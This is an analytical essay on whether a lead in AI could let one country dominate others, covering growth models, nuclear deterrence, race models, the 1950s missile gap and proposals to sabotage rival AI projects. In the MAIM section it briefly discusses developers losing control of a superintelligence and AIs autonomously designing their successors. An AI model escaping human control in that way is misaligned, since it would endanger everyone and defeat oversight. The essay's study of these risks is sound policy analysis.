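Most published forecasts of economic growth with AI are far below 20% a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes two from 2023, when AI could do much less, which expect AI to add 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. An economic model by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that AI agents could add 3.8 points. If that raised one country's growth from 3% to 6.8% a year while the rest of the world stayed at 3%, the country would need about 60 years to go from a quarter of world output to three-quarters.

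The calculation also assumes that nobody else gets the technology in the meantime. If a rival of equal size gets it six months later and then also grows 20% a year, the leader's output stays about 10% higher (1.2^0.5 ≈ 1.10) for as long as both keep growing at that rate. A 10% lead is worth having but would not let one country dominate the other.

The same lead in time produces a larger economic gap if growth accelerates. A country six months ahead has an economy 41% larger than its rival's when both double every year, and more than three times as large when both grow tenfold every year. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post on the EA Forum, compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France, who spread out when the road turns downhill even though the time between them stays the same.

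Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why growth might accelerate. At present a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and good robots it could, and those workers would produce still more output. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so a bigger economy grows faster. Take two economies that do not trade, with outputs of 60 and 40, and let k be 0.001. They start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. The larger one has 69% of their combined output after ten years and 86% after fifteen. In the seventeenth year the formula makes its output infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can describe only a temporary phase.

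Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If the United States had 25% of world output and cut itself off, the other 75% would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, which the United States and its allies already have. But no country can make advanced chips by itself, so a sudden break in trade would be expensive for everyone.

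Forethought thinks the most convincing objection is that other countries could copy the leader. OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph showing that longer reasoning gave better results, made it much easier for others to build similar models. The leading country would also want to use other countries' factories. American AI might, for example, direct German workers to build robots in German factories, leaving the robots in Germany. Forethought therefore thinks the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop copying, most likely by an American-led alliance extending today's export controls on chips.

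A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so they would fall behind if AI made research much faster. That seems right about stolen documents but is less convincing about distillation, since a rival can use its own AI to collect and learn from the answers the leader's AI gives.

### AI that improves AI

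AI research may speed up before the wider economy does, because AI can help to build its own successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes it as a flywheel that could enlarge any lead. But he expects the speed of experiments to limit research eventually, however capable the AI becomes. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

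S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster, and the other 10% takes as long as before, research goes about nine times faster. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, research would go only ten times faster.

If the leader reaches that point six months before its rival, it makes about four and a half years' worth of progress, at the old rate, before the rival gets there. The rival then speeds up in the same way, so it stays six months behind, but those six months now contain far more research. To benefit, the leader has to turn several years' worth of ideas into something useful in half a year. The gap grows beyond six months only if the rival learns less from the leader than before or lacks the chips to follow.

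The United States still has far more chips than China, so it can run many more AI researchers and experiments. Los Alamos researchers estimate that AI agents could try tens of thousands of variations on an algorithm for a few hundred dollars, according to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*. Missile tests are too expensive to run on that scale.

### Why nuclear weapons make dominance difficult

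The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with most of the world's output could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025). North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot invade it without risking the destruction of cities. Fearon thinks this would still be true if AI made the American economy many times larger.

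An attacker would have to remove the rival's *second strike*, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to do this on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons, block the launch order, or shoot down the surviving missiles.

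Destroying them all is much harder than destroying most of them. If the attacker has a probability p of destroying each of n targets, and the outcomes are independent, it destroys all of them with probability

pⁿ

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs about a 99.95% chance against each one. A single missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

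Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate a first strike's chance of success, because nobody can rehearse one. According to Foreign Affairs, AI gets its best results when a machine can check the answer, as in a mathematical proof. A president considering a first strike could not have the AI's estimate checked this way.

Some strategists think a strike could have some value even if it missed some of the enemy's weapons. American policy has long included "damage limitation", the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic theorists reply that even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons would do unacceptable damage. This disagreement is about how much a government would be willing to lose, so better evidence about AI will not settle it.

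### Codebreaking and cyberattack

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND told US senators that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate with one of its own. He asked them to imagine a model equal to a million of the world's best programmers. Such a model could do enormous harm, but the victim in his example would still have its nuclear weapons.

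To defeat a nuclear-armed rival this way, the attacker would have to break into networks that aren't connected to the internet, block every route for sending orders, and keep them blocked until it had destroyed the weapons. The United States commands its nuclear forces through more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Even silencing a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to start retaliation if its leaders were dead.

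Codebreaking could help an attacker find weapons or send false orders, and the discoveries announced in December 2026 show that AI can find weaknesses in encryption that people rely on. But a government can send its most important orders using printed tables of random codes. If it uses each code only once and keeps the tables secret, no mathematical advance can break the codes.

Cyberattack needs less physical production than the other routes, so it could become possible soonest, though testing would delay it. An attacker that tested its methods on the real networks might appear to be starting a war, and if it tested them on a copy of a secret network, the copy would be only as accurate as its intelligence. Fearon thinks the effects would probably also be temporary. He accepts that a country able to disable a rival's military communications while protecting its own could gain a great deal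 in a conventional war, at least briefly. Such an advantage could decide a battle over Taiwan without letting either country dominate the other.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Radar does not work through seawater, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that can hide in tunnels and under bridges. AI could search satellite images for the trucks and combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar to look for submarines.

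Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes building large fleets of satellites, some with radar to look for the wakes of moving submarines and others with lasers that can detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. He also points out that in peacetime most submarines are in port and most missile trucks are in their garrisons, so an attacker that struck without warning might have to find only a few submarines at sea.

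That is a good reply to the argument that the ocean is too big to search. But a government that noticed the satellites could send more submarines to sea and move its trucks around. It could also play recordings of submarines underwater, build dummy trucks and hang netting over roads, none of which requires advanced AI. Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining so much uncertain data may be impossible for any computer. He also thinks AI may improve deception more than detection, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Winter-Levy stops short of calling the problem impossible, but he cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

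Twenty years could bring more progress if AI speeds up research. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. The example is illustrative, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can yet predict the size of the effect. Magnetic sensors might improve greatly if AI discovered materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, but as of February 2026 nobody had confirmed such a discovery. A navy that found these materials would still have to make many sensors and place them in the ocean, sometimes where its rival could remove them.

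The United States has had a partial advantage of this kind before. From the 1960s to the 1980s it could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. It never became confident enough to attempt a first strike, and Soviet submarines became quieter.

### Missile defence

Pimpale says that the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fires four at each incoming missile, it has about a 96% chance of stopping each one, but it runs out of interceptors after eleven missiles. The chance of stopping all eleven is about 63%. Russia has hundreds of missiles, and each can carry decoys that cost far less than an interceptor.

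Pimpale argues that AI could change these costs. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender loses the competition, but the defender would win if AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating engineering and office work. With that reduction, he thinks a superpower could afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, a much larger version of the Brilliant Pebbles system that Teller and Wood promoted in 1988.

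Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold cost reduction would be difficult. At two rocket companies he examines, production accounts for 31–51% of spending, and research and administration for the rest. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Large savings are possible, because some production costs are engineers' salaries, and Pimpale notes that a $100,000 satellite part may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. But a tenfold reduction would bring his $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the attacker could still add decoys.

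A shield in orbit would also be easy to see, unless its builder passed it off as something else, such as data centres. The rival would have years to respond. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of miles under any missile shield. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. The Soviet engineers who studied Reagan's shield likewise found that countermeasures would cost relatively little.

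### Faster weapons research

AI might also let a country develop a series of better weapons faster than a rival could respond to any of them. This possibility does not depend on a particular invention, so a flaw in one would not rule it out. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to build the capabilities for a disarming strike. He thinks the rival would struggle to keep up because the leading country would respond more quickly to each countermeasure.

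Building would take two to five years, much longer than a seven-month lead. Unless the lead had grown a great deal, the rival would have equally good AI well before the leader finished building, and could use it to design countermeasures. The leader would still be ahead in production, but the rival would also have the AI capability that made the plan possible.

Fearon is also sceptical about production. Even a brilliant drone design needs factories, suppliers and thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests, and an army then has to learn to use the drone. He thinks the largest military benefit may go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient. That could matter a great deal in a long conventional war, but it would not make a nuclear-armed enemy safe to invade.

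In an OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues distinguish between gradual and abrupt progress. If AI's military benefits grow gradually with computing power, a country that is behind can tolerate being behind. If they arrive suddenly, a small lead could be decisive, and the country behind has more reason to act early. Pruet and colleagues do not say which is more likely. They have an interest in the subject, since OpenAI sells AI to governments and the paper recommends closer cooperation between governments and AI companies. They also suggest tracking each country's AI computing power, which would draw attention to what OpenAI is spending most of its money on. But they report doubts too, including the argument that AI could slow science by making wrong theories more useful.

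### Invention, copying and adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. He studied earlier industrial revolutions and found that the country that came out ahead had spread a general technology, such as electricity or computers, through its whole economy. He told the China Leadership Monitor that one nation can hardly monopolise all the innovations in such a technology, and that education and training determine who benefits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of his book, applies this to Japan. Japanese companies were excellent innovators in the 1980s, but the United States had far more software engineers, who put computers to use across the economy.

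By this standard, the United States may be further ahead than benchmarks suggest. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* notes that Ding thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than most people assume. The cases he studied took decades, but AI may spread faster because its users need few new machines. His theory also concerns whole economies, whereas a codebreaking agency can benefit from a discovery as soon as a few dozen of its staff know how to use it.

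RAND's December 2026 article in Foreign Affairs accepts that being first matters, but only briefly. It expects private companies and universities to make most of the discoveries using commercial models, and rivals to learn of them soon afterwards. The article therefore urges Washington to build a "conversion machine", meaning the ability to spot important discoveries and turn them into working defences or weapons before others do.

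The timing can be put in a simple formula. If a rival makes a discovery L months after the leader, and the two take c₁ and c₂ months to put it into service, the leader has the new capability to itself for

W = L + c₂ − c₁

months. Suppose L is seven and the leader needs 24 months. If the rival needs 36, the leader has 19 months alone. If the rival needs only 12, W is −5, and the rival has the capability first even though it discovered it later. The Cipher Brief makes a similar point, that a lead of a few months means little when armed forces take years to absorb AI. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told OpenAI's researchers that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces adopt it. He compared an institution that cannot do so to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

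### What 2026 has changed

The strongest new evidence that a lead in AI could be decisive is that AI now makes major discoveries. In February, Pruet and colleagues called it an open question whether AI could produce surprises as important as the quantum algorithm that threatens encryption. By December, a mathematician had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption that is in use. These results make it much more plausible that AI could speed up weapons research. They also show that a company can make a militarily important discovery inside a data centre, where a foreign government cannot see it.

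Other events of the year suggest that such a lead would be brief. Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses separately, and several cheaper models could find the software flaws that led Washington to restrict Fable 5. The year's clearest advances were also in mathematics and software, where machines can check answers and nothing physical has to be built. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI can find a submarine or make a cheap interceptor.

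Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts and could be at least partly settled before anyone builds a system meant to disarm a rival. Engineers could test how deep a laser can see into the ocean, and companies' accounts will show how far AI cuts the cost of building rockets. Computer scientists can examine Geist's claim that no machine could combine the data well enough.

Most of the other arguments are about speed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that nuclear deterrence survived partly because missile technology advanced in small steps. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it might have been able to disarm the Soviets. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect deterrence to last, but they agree that very rapid progress could leave a country vulnerable for a time. They and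 Pimpale disagree mainly about whether an attacker can build faster than a defender can adapt.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare for AGI, regardless of who reaches it first, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against new AI-enabled weapons. These measures would help most against threats a government can see coming, such as thousands of new satellites. Winter-Levy points out that a country could also become much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. This would require no new satellites or sensors, so its rivals might not know they had to respond.

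## How rivals respond to a claim of decisive advantage

A government that hears a rival will soon gain a decisive advantage usually has to respond before it can find out whether the claim is true. If the possible loss is large, racing can make sense even when the claim is probably false. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of long-range missiles he mostly did not have, and the United States went on to build more than a thousand of its own. Some strategists expect governments to sabotage a rival's AI project before it can succeed. Inspections could calm some of these fears, but AI is harder to inspect than missiles, and an inspection that confirms a claim gives the rival more reason to race.

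### Why a doubtful claim can start a race

An illustration with invented numbers shows the mechanism. State A announces that it will soon have a decisive AI system. If the claim is true and State B ignores it, B loses 100. If B races, it keeps up, but it spends 20 whether the claim is true or not. Let p be the probability that B gives to the claim. Ignoring it costs 100p on average, so racing is cheaper if

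100p > 20, or p > 0.2

B races even though it gives the claim only a 25% chance of being true. A's government then sees B buying chips and hiding its research, and cannot tell whether B is reacting to the announcement or had planned to get ahead all along. A speeds up too, and B takes this as a sign that the claim was true.

The threshold depends on how much racing helps. If racing only halves the loss from a true claim, B's expected loss from racing is 20 + 50p, and B should race only if the claim is more than 40% likely to be true. In a formal model from RAND with the same basic structure, each state weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that perception could also lead to war. Even if AI could never make a disarming first strike possible, a government that believed its rival was close to being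 able to launch one might attack to prevent it.

People who favour racing often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that one state's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race. The textbook dilemma leaves out this effect because its players choose once, without seeing each other's choice, whereas governments watch each other for years and can respond to what they see.

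### A model of corner-cutting

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, ask how much safety competing developers would give up to finish first. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety effort s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

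A team receives 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is the teams' *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety effort by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs ε/2. The gain and the cost balance at s = µ/(2e), so the probability of disaster is

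1 − µ/(2e)

as long as µ is below 2e. Above that, both teams choose complete safety. With e = 1 and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety effort of 0.75 and the risk is 25%.

If each team knows only its own capability, the formula becomes 1 − 2µ/(3(e + 1)), and the risk doubles to 50%. The table gives the results at maximum enmity for all three assumptions about information, and adds a case in which skill matters more.

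| What the two teams know | Risk at µ = 1.5 | Risk at µ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 15% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

Information raises the risk because teams can use it to tell when a gamble would help them. A team with no information has an even chance of winning and little reason to take risks. A team that learns it is weak will cut safety because it would otherwise probably lose, while a team that learns it is strong can be careful and still probably win. The stronger team wins, so a disaster is likely only if both are weak.

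When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader instead bases its safety effort on the size of its lead, Δ, and chooses Δ/e. At maximum enmity, a leader that is only 0.2 ahead accepts an 80% chance of disaster, however skilled both teams are. As µ rises, two closely matched teams become much more common than two weak ones, which is why public information is twice as dangerous as private information in the right-hand column.

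This result depends on enmity. If e and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% with private information, so openness reduces it. Adding competitors usually increases the risk. For teams that know nothing, with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, having five teams raises it from 25% to 70%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer projects can afford to train a frontier model.

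A claim that AI will be decisive raises e in this model, whether or not the claim is true, because it makes coming second seem worse. If both teams in the 25% example instead came to believe that a rival's success was only three-quarters as bad as a disaster, the risk would fall to zero.

### Adding luck

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but let the weaker side win by luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

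exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 65% chance if m is 6. As m becomes very large, the leader wins for certain, as in the earlier paper.

With this change, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In one example, public information becomes more dangerous at m = 6. Below that, two evenly matched states have little to gain by cutting safety, because luck may decide the result anyway. Openness also lets states discover when one is far ahead, in which case both can compete less. The papers therefore disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about luck. In both, total ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own strength, but no government can make itself ignorant of its own capabilities.

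Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when developers know how to turn effort into results, for example when they are improving an existing technology. That describes frontier AI fairly well. Companies spend billions on computing because more of it has reliably produced better models. When m is high, two close rivals become more dangerous if each knows how advanced the other is. However, both papers assume a single prize that one side wins outright. If a rival can match the leader within seven months, the side that comes second loses less, and both sides have less reason to take risks.

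Real people also cut corners when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate money, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Participants' general attitude to risk, their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and their fear of falling behind all helped to explain who took risks. Participants endangered only their own winnings, so the experiment leaves out the harm a reckless developer would do to others. People might take fewer risks if other people's lives were at stake, or more if they shared the loss with others.

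### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In the summer of 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev then boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He announced on February 5, 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, according to the CIA (1975). When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power", according to Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association.

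The Americans believed in the missile gap. The CIA's internal study *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) lists their forecasts. In December 1957 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 it predicted 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* shows that all the agencies thought more than 200 unlikely, though the Air Force expected a number near the top of the range. In September 1961 the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

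Even that figure was too high. Records published by the State Department show that the Soviet Union deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers. The first of these went on duty in January 1960, four months after the first American ICBM, and the Soviet Union never had more ICBMs than the United States during the supposed missile gap.

The analysts had good evidence about Soviet tests, because they could track missiles in flight, but very little about production. In a draft briefing of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the weapon was too important for them to say nothing. Because Soviet security was so tight, the analysts did not treat the lack of evidence of deployed missiles as evidence that there were none. This was reasonable, but it meant that little could prove a high forecast wrong.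 They also assumed that Soviet leaders would build such a valuable weapon quickly, but those leaders had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design.

The missile gap is a standard example of threat inflation. Thielmann blames much of it on people confusing what was possible with what was probable. Officials estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* build, and politicians compared this with how many the United States *planned* to build. The Defense Department didn't start giving Congress a figure for what the Soviets probably would do until January 1960.

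Some who cited high estimates of Soviet missiles stood to gain from them. The Air Force, which would operate most American ICBMs, gave the highest estimates. Even in September 1961 it thought the Soviets probably had about 50 launchers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common story that Kennedy was not told the real position until he became president. Thielmann cautions that motives are hard to establish, and the Air Force seems to have believed its numbers, since it stuck to them after the election. Thielmann sees the same danger when governments hire companies to assess a foreign weapon and may later pay them to counter it.

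Khrushchev's boasts were only part of the cause. The CIA study gives more weight to Sputnik and the real missile tests, and lists his statements among several other influences. Without Sputnik, few Americans would have taken seriously his boast about producing missiles like sausages, although the launch proved only that Soviet rockets were powerful, not that there were many of them. A claim is most persuasive when the person making it has just done something impressive and related, even if that doesn't prove the main point.

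The United States had about 40 ICBMs by 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of these entered service after the correction of September 1961, so fear of a missile gap explains the start of the build-up better than its size. The Soviet Union also kept building and had 105 to 120 operational launchers by October 1963. For a few years, Khrushchev probably gained some of the influence he wanted from missiles he did not have, but he also gave American supporters of a larger force their best argument.

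Emery-Xu and his co-authors use the episode to illustrate their model. Khrushchev hoped the Americans would believe they were far behind and give up. But he kept the real numbers secret, so the Americans relied on their own estimates, concluded that they were the weaker side, and sped up. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and set off no race with its rivals. Both examples fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it. The missile build-up also fits less well than it seems to because, as they point out, building a thousand copies of a working missile is different from rushing to invent a dangerous new technology.

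### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that fears a rival's decisive lead could try to stop the rival instead of racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, predict that great powers will do this. They call the resulting stand-off *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

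The rivals would have several options, which the paper arranges from mild to severe:

- spying on developers' offices, phones and messages;
- covert sabotage, such as stealing a model or quietly spoiling its training so that it performs badly;
- open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or the power stations that supply them;
- missile strikes on the same targets;
- threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

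Hendrycks and colleagues think that this situation already exists, because a large data centre is easy to find and hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, and spies or hackers could still get in. They therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. China would see the site from space and would have reason to attack it, both because the project might succeed and because its builders might lose control of the superintelligence.

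They worry about the second danger as much as the first. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations showed that the actual risk was lower. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race might accept a ten per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI because they think losing to a rival would be worse.

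The paper also proposes ways to keep the stand-off from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.

**Detection.** In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could tell how close a rival was to superintelligence. They can see chips and data centres but not a better algorithm, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials who had been watching China closely. A government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Each side would have reason to understate its progress, so even a truthful denial would be hard to believe.

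In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to automate a similar judgement by feeding signs of a possible American attack, such as stocks in blood banks, into a system called VRYAN. Soviet intelligence officers earned credit for sending in reports, so they sent in bad ones. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described the system to Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025.

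Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals, and that inspections would improve that information. This is true, but a policy of attacking before a project succeeds needs better information than most policies, because a government that overestimates its rival may start a war, whereas in a race the same mistake wastes money.

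Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas AI improves in small steps and no single step obviously justifies sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a clear line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design their successors without people. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that deterrence can work even when the line is vague. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be for it to respond with nuclear weapons, yet nobody has brought down its power grid.

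The events of 2026 support Wildeford and Delaney on this point. AI now does much of the work of building new models at the leading companies, but people still direct that work. A foreign intelligence service would have to work out when people had stopped making the important decisions, and even the company's managers might disagree about that.

A state that sabotages a data centre might be attacked in return. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and then their threat of sabotage would not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys,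 so it might as well continue and hope that its project survives.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. Small attacks would warn the developer, make it spend money on protection, and push it towards less alarming methods. If the developer ignored every attack, its rivals would know that it meant to dominate. But a state might also protect its data centres because somebody keeps attacking them. This would be the security dilemma again, because the attacker would then see the protection as proof of bad intentions.

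If governments did adopt this policy, it would become dangerous for a company to exaggerate its progress. A developer that tells investors it will soon automate all AI research would also be telling foreign militaries that it is about to cross the line. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the critics from RAND, favors mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

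### Does the language of racing matter?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race existed. Such talk could make other countries feel threatened, discourage cooperation and leave less room to discuss how to use AI well. It could also start a real race, in which developers would neglect safety. They wanted governments and researchers to describe AI as a shared project instead.

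The contrary view is that rivals respond to capabilities and interests, not to claims. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign technology and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on it. On this view, they would do so without any provocative speech, and softer language would not stop them. History offers some support. Stalin rushed to build a bomb only after Hiroshima, despite years of earlier intelligence reports, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that an American bomb project existed because fission research had stopped appearing in journals. Soviet ministries did use Reagan's speech on missile defence to get money, but mostly for projects they already had.

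Claims of advantage probably matter most when rivals cannot measure the capability being claimed. Outsiders could not count Soviet missiles in 1959, so Khrushchev's statements influenced their estimates. His statements lost their influence once American satellites had photographed the launch sites. Scharre argues that AI capabilities are also hard to measure, since a general can count the other side's tanks but cannot easily tell whose drone software is better without fighting. Rhetoric can therefore have more influence, and both sides are more likely to expect to win.

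The American government now officially describes military AI as a race. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" through seven "Pace-Setting Projects", wider access to military data and more computing power. In a passage quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the strategy states, "This transformation is a race", and says that the United States already leads its adversaries in bringing AI into its forces.

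Scharre sees no AI arms race in the sense scholars use, a period when two rivals push each other's military spending above normal levels. He told Rodriguez that AI made up about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, citing a Bloomberg estimate from a couple of years earlier. "That's not even a priority", he said, adding that the real priority was the F-35 fighter. He describes an "adoption competition" over who learns to use the technology well, and thinks the American armed forces are at least five years behind the companies.

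His figure is a good check on what officials said before 2026, but it predates the new strategy, so it doesn't show whether the Pentagon has since increased its spending to match its statements. It also leaves out private spending. One per cent of a budget of about $850 billion is $8.5 billion, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic raised when it sold shares in November. A Chinese planner who looked only at the Pentagon's accounts would miss most of the American effort.

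The memo is mostly about adoption, so Scharre and the Pentagon disagree less about the contest than the word "dominance" suggests. China was already writing about "intelligentised" warfare in 2019, seven years before the memo, so the memo cannot have started Chinese plans for military AI, though American rhetoric may have strengthened them.

### What inspectors could change

Inspection could help State B in the earlier illustration. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A's claim is true, which is enough to make it race. An inspector now tests A's system. The test confirms 90% of true claims and, by mistake, 10% of false ones. If the claim fails the test, B's estimate falls to

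(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

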